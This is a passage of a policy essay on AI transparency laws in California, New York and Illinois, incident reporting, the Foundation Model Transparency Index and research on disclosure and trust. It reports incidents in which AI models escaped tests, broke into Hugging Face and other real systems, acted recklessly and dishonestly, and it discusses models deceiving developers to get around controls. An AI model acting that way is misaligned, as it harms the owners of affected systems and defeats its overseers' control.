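The figures for fines come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The Illinois reporting deadline comes from the software vendor Airia. In California and New York, a developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours about an incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

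New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, according to the text from the New York State Senate, so the company cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Large developers must also register with the state, renew their registration every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But legislators cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

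Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside check on companies' compliance. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley describes this as a shift from self-reporting to verification in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). An auditor may confirm that a company kept its promises without saying whether they were strong enough. The company also pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

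The fines are too small to deter a large company by themselves. In the previous section's example, a company faced an 80% chance of detection and a \$500 million loss of reputation, so it would keep its promise if breaking it earned less than \$400 million. Adding a \$1 million fine raises that limit only to \$400.8 million. But if published frameworks and whistleblowers also raise the chance of detection to 90%, the limit rises to about \$451 million. So most of the laws' effect on behaviour probably depends on whether they help people notice a broken promise.

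### SB 53's first year

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Without a numerical threshold, a company that promises extra safeguards once a model gives hackers "significant" help can decide later what counts as significant.

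The public has learned very little from the incident reports. Companies send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and does not have to publish an anonymised summary until 2027. Large developers also send the office regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The law also did not cover the year's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The state said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if it causes no harm, but only if it happens outside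 a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger computer security and the monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and testing.

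California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that inadequate safeguards had led to the break-in (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The accusation quoted in Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) concerns how OpenAI built and monitored its AI agents, whereas SB 53 mainly covers what companies disclose.

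SB 53's defenders see it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that early rules may entrench bad policies and late ones may leave people unprotected, and that disclosure gives legislators information in the meantime. On this view, the Hugging Face case was useful because it showed legislators that their definition of an incident was too narrow. But legislators learned this from OpenAI and Hugging Face, not from a report that SB 53 required.

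Critics object that the law does too little to check what companies write. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law produces only "disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed two laws to accredit and register AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026).

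Stricter proposals are now under discussion. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) recommends that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. These are only recommendations, and in 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger bill passed by the legislature, SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and a means of shutting models down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have generally failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law.

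### Federal testing behind closed doors

The federal government has taken almost the opposite approach to the states. Under the voluntary framework in the June 2026 executive order, companies would give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

California doesn't require officials to test a company's model, though anyone can read the company's account of its safety work. Officials can test the model under the federal arrangement, but the public doesn't know what they look for, what result would worry them or what they can do about it. In thirty days with a model, officials could learn things that a company would never put in a report, but they could also miss something important without anybody outside finding out.

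Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models on them, and detailed results on hacking or weapons could help attackers. But it could keep both secret and still publish the types of risk it tests for, how many models it has tested and its rules for asking a company to delay a release.

The secrecy also hinders cooperation with the states. SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least about as strict, but the state can't compare rules it hasn't seen. CSIS notes that the federal government wants a national framework that would override state laws. If Congress overrode those laws and left only the present testing arrangement, the public would lose its right to the published frameworks.

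### What the Transparency Index measures

The best-known measure of how much AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team has published since 2023. The index scores each company out of 100 for what it discloses about its main model. The subjects covered include training data, risk mitigation and economic impact (Stanford University, 2025).

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covered 13 companies. The best scored around 75, the middle group around 35 and the worst around 15. Companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power used in training. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

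The fall in scores probably overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria, and it added questions about how companies acquire data, monitor their models and track how the models are used. A company that published the same information as in 2024 could therefore have received a lower score. The 2025 edition also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

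Whether a company takes part in the index also affects its score. In 2024 companies wrote reports for the researchers, which revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 criteria. If all of that information earned points, the average score would have been about 41 without it, close to the 2025 figure. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that in 2025 seven companies submitted their own reports, while the index team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's. Some of the difference between companies' scores may therefore reflect which of them chose to take part.

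A high score doesn't show that a company is safe or honest. IBM came first, but its models are far from the frontier, so it has fewer dangerous capabilities to report and fewer secrets that rivals want. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that companies selling mainly to other businesses are much more transparent than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Meta's low score shows that a company can let anyone download its model's weights and still disclose little about how it made the model.

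### Experiments on disclosure and trust

California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit from access to information". Surveys seem to support them. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Fewer than half were willing to trust AI systems, but about four in five said they would be more willing if assurances such as independent checks were in place. However, people don't always accurately predict how they will react to information, and experiments have had more mixed results.

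In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec tested three levels of disclosure on 103 students in an online course. The students graded each other's work, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or careless markers. One group saw only their final grade, another also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw both the explanation and the original marks. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, but the explanation prevented most of this loss. Adding the original marks lowered trust again. Disclosure made little difference to trust among students who got the grade they expected.

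The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had only about 34 students, and fewer still were disappointed. But the pattern is plausible. An explanation gives a disappointed student a reason for the result, while the original marks give the student grounds to dispute it. Being able to dispute a grade is a benefit if the grade was wrong, even though trust falls.

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compared how access to an algorithm and an explanation of its decision affect trust. Participants read about a government algorithm that had refused somebody a visa or flagged somebody for possible welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than telling participants that the algorithm was open to inspection, though the effects differed between the two scenarios. Most people can't inspect an algorithm themselves, so they gain little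 from permission to do so.

More information can also make people worse at judging a system. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Participants who could see how the model calculated its estimates were better at predicting the estimates of a simple model, but no more likely to follow them. They were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because the extra details distracted them.

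The clearest cases of disclosure lowering trust come from *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments on people who admit to using AI in their work. Trust fell by about 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by about 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI than when the person who used it did.

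Whether a company keeps more trust by staying silent therefore depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose that admitting something lowers trust by 16%, as with the professor, and that exposure by others lowers it by 24%, a figure invented for illustration. Silence then lowers trust less on average if the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. Whistleblower protections and audits raise that chance, so they can make voluntary disclosure more attractive even to a company that cares only about its reputation.

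These experiments are only a rough guide to trust in AI developers. A student judging a grade has a personal stake and sees the result at once, whereas few people will read a safety framework. The experiments also varied information about a particular system or a person's use of AI, rather than about developers. A closer test would show people reports from several developers, some audited and some not, and measure whether readers trust the reliable developers more.

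### Trust in the trustworthy

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, and that raising trust in general is the wrong goal. Someone is trustworthy in a given matter if they are competent, honest and reliable in it. A campaign that made the public trust every AI developer more would do harm if some did not deserve it.

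O'Neill is also sceptical of transparency. Publishing large amounts of information does not help people who cannot find what matters in it or judge whether it is true. It can even make the information worse, because people tend to write evasively when they know outsiders will read everything they write. She thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy. People need information they can check to decide whom to trust, and she suggests that an organisation gives good evidence of its reliability by making itself vulnerable to the people it deals with. For example, a shop that accepts returns will lose money if its goods are bad.

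A calculation with invented numbers shows why checking matters. Suppose half of all developers are trustworthy. If 95% of trustworthy developers and 90% of the others publish a framework, because the law requires it, then the chance that a developer with a framework is trustworthy is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90} \approx 0.51,$$

hardly better than a coin toss. Now suppose an independent audit passes 90% of the trustworthy developers and 30% of the others. The chance that a developer that passes is trustworthy is then $0.9/(0.9+0.3)$, or 75%. (Readers can still learn something from what a framework contains, if they know enough to compare it with others.)

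A specialist may be able to tell from a long technical report whether a developer's tests were any good, but most people need somebody they trust to read it for them. O'Neill's argument is therefore a reason to prefer Illinois's audits to a longer list of mandatory disclosures, provided the auditors are independent and publish enough for other experts to check their work.

### When a developer reports its own failures

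Several developers' models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models had been told they were working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

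Anthropic faulted the models as well as the configuration mistake, because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in these four cases.

The reports count against Anthropic's competence, since its test setup failed and its models did harm. They also count in favour of its honesty, because the company described in detail events that embarrassed it, and the organisations affected could contradict any false claims. On O'Neill's view, a reader should trust Anthropic's incident reports somewhat more, but have somewhat less confidence in its control over its tests.

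Anthropic's disclosure of the break-ins is limited evidence of its honesty, because the owners of the affected systems might have discovered them and made them public, leaving Anthropic with little choice. Anthropic also investigated itself and decided which facts to include. Outsiders have stronger evidence from a separate incident, in which one of Anthropic's models attacked a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis in October, so readers could compare the two accounts. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

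Counting reported incidents is a poor way to compare developers. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents. One detects and publishes eight of them, while the other detects and publishes two. The more careful company appears four times as dangerous. If customers and journalists reward the lower number, companies have a reason to stop looking for incidents. Requiring every developer to search its test records in the same way would make the numbers easier to compare.

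People may also overreact to honest reports of mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A developer that reports its models' mistakes could therefore lose customers to a less reliable competitor that reports nothing, which is an argument for requiring all developers to report them.

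### What disclosure costs

Compliance takes staff time, and fixed costs take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A law that costs \$5 million a year to meet would take 1% of revenue from a company with \$500 million and 0.01% from one with \$50 billion. The revenue threshold exempts startups, but a company just above it has to do much the same work as OpenAI. Darren Kimura, a technology executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, made a similar point about the tougher rules OpenAI asked for, arguing that a large company can absorb costs that its competitors may not.

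Writing reports is probably a small part of these costs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) did not measure the cost of the reports it proposes, but predicts that each will be fairly cheap for developers that already write up their tests. Securing the tests is more expensive. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law that only requires companies to describe their precautions will slow research much less than one that requires specific precautions.

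Disclosure could also reveal secrets to competitors or attackers. The state laws address this by allowing redactions and keeping incident reports confidential. Safety frameworks also contain little that would help a rival train a better model. But confidentiality makes it harder for the public to check what companies report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that companies could understate the risks of their internal models if no outsider can examine them, though it argues that the written record gives them a reason to be accurate. Moses, however, claims that companies' internal risk reports consistently underestimate threats.

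A more likely problem is that companies will publish documents that satisfy the law but tell readers almost nothing. This has already happened under a separate California law on training data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave general descriptions that followed the law's request for a "high-level summary" but left out details of particular datasets.

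Vague answers can be the sensible choice for a company. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that the likely penalty for ignoring California's data law is at most \$2,500 per violation, while an honest answer could expose a developer to much larger claims under copyright or privacy law. Tougher fines would help only if regulators could tell a vague answer from a complete one. They would need either a precise list of required disclosures, as the patent office has for gene sequences, or an auditor who can see the data and report on it without publishing it.
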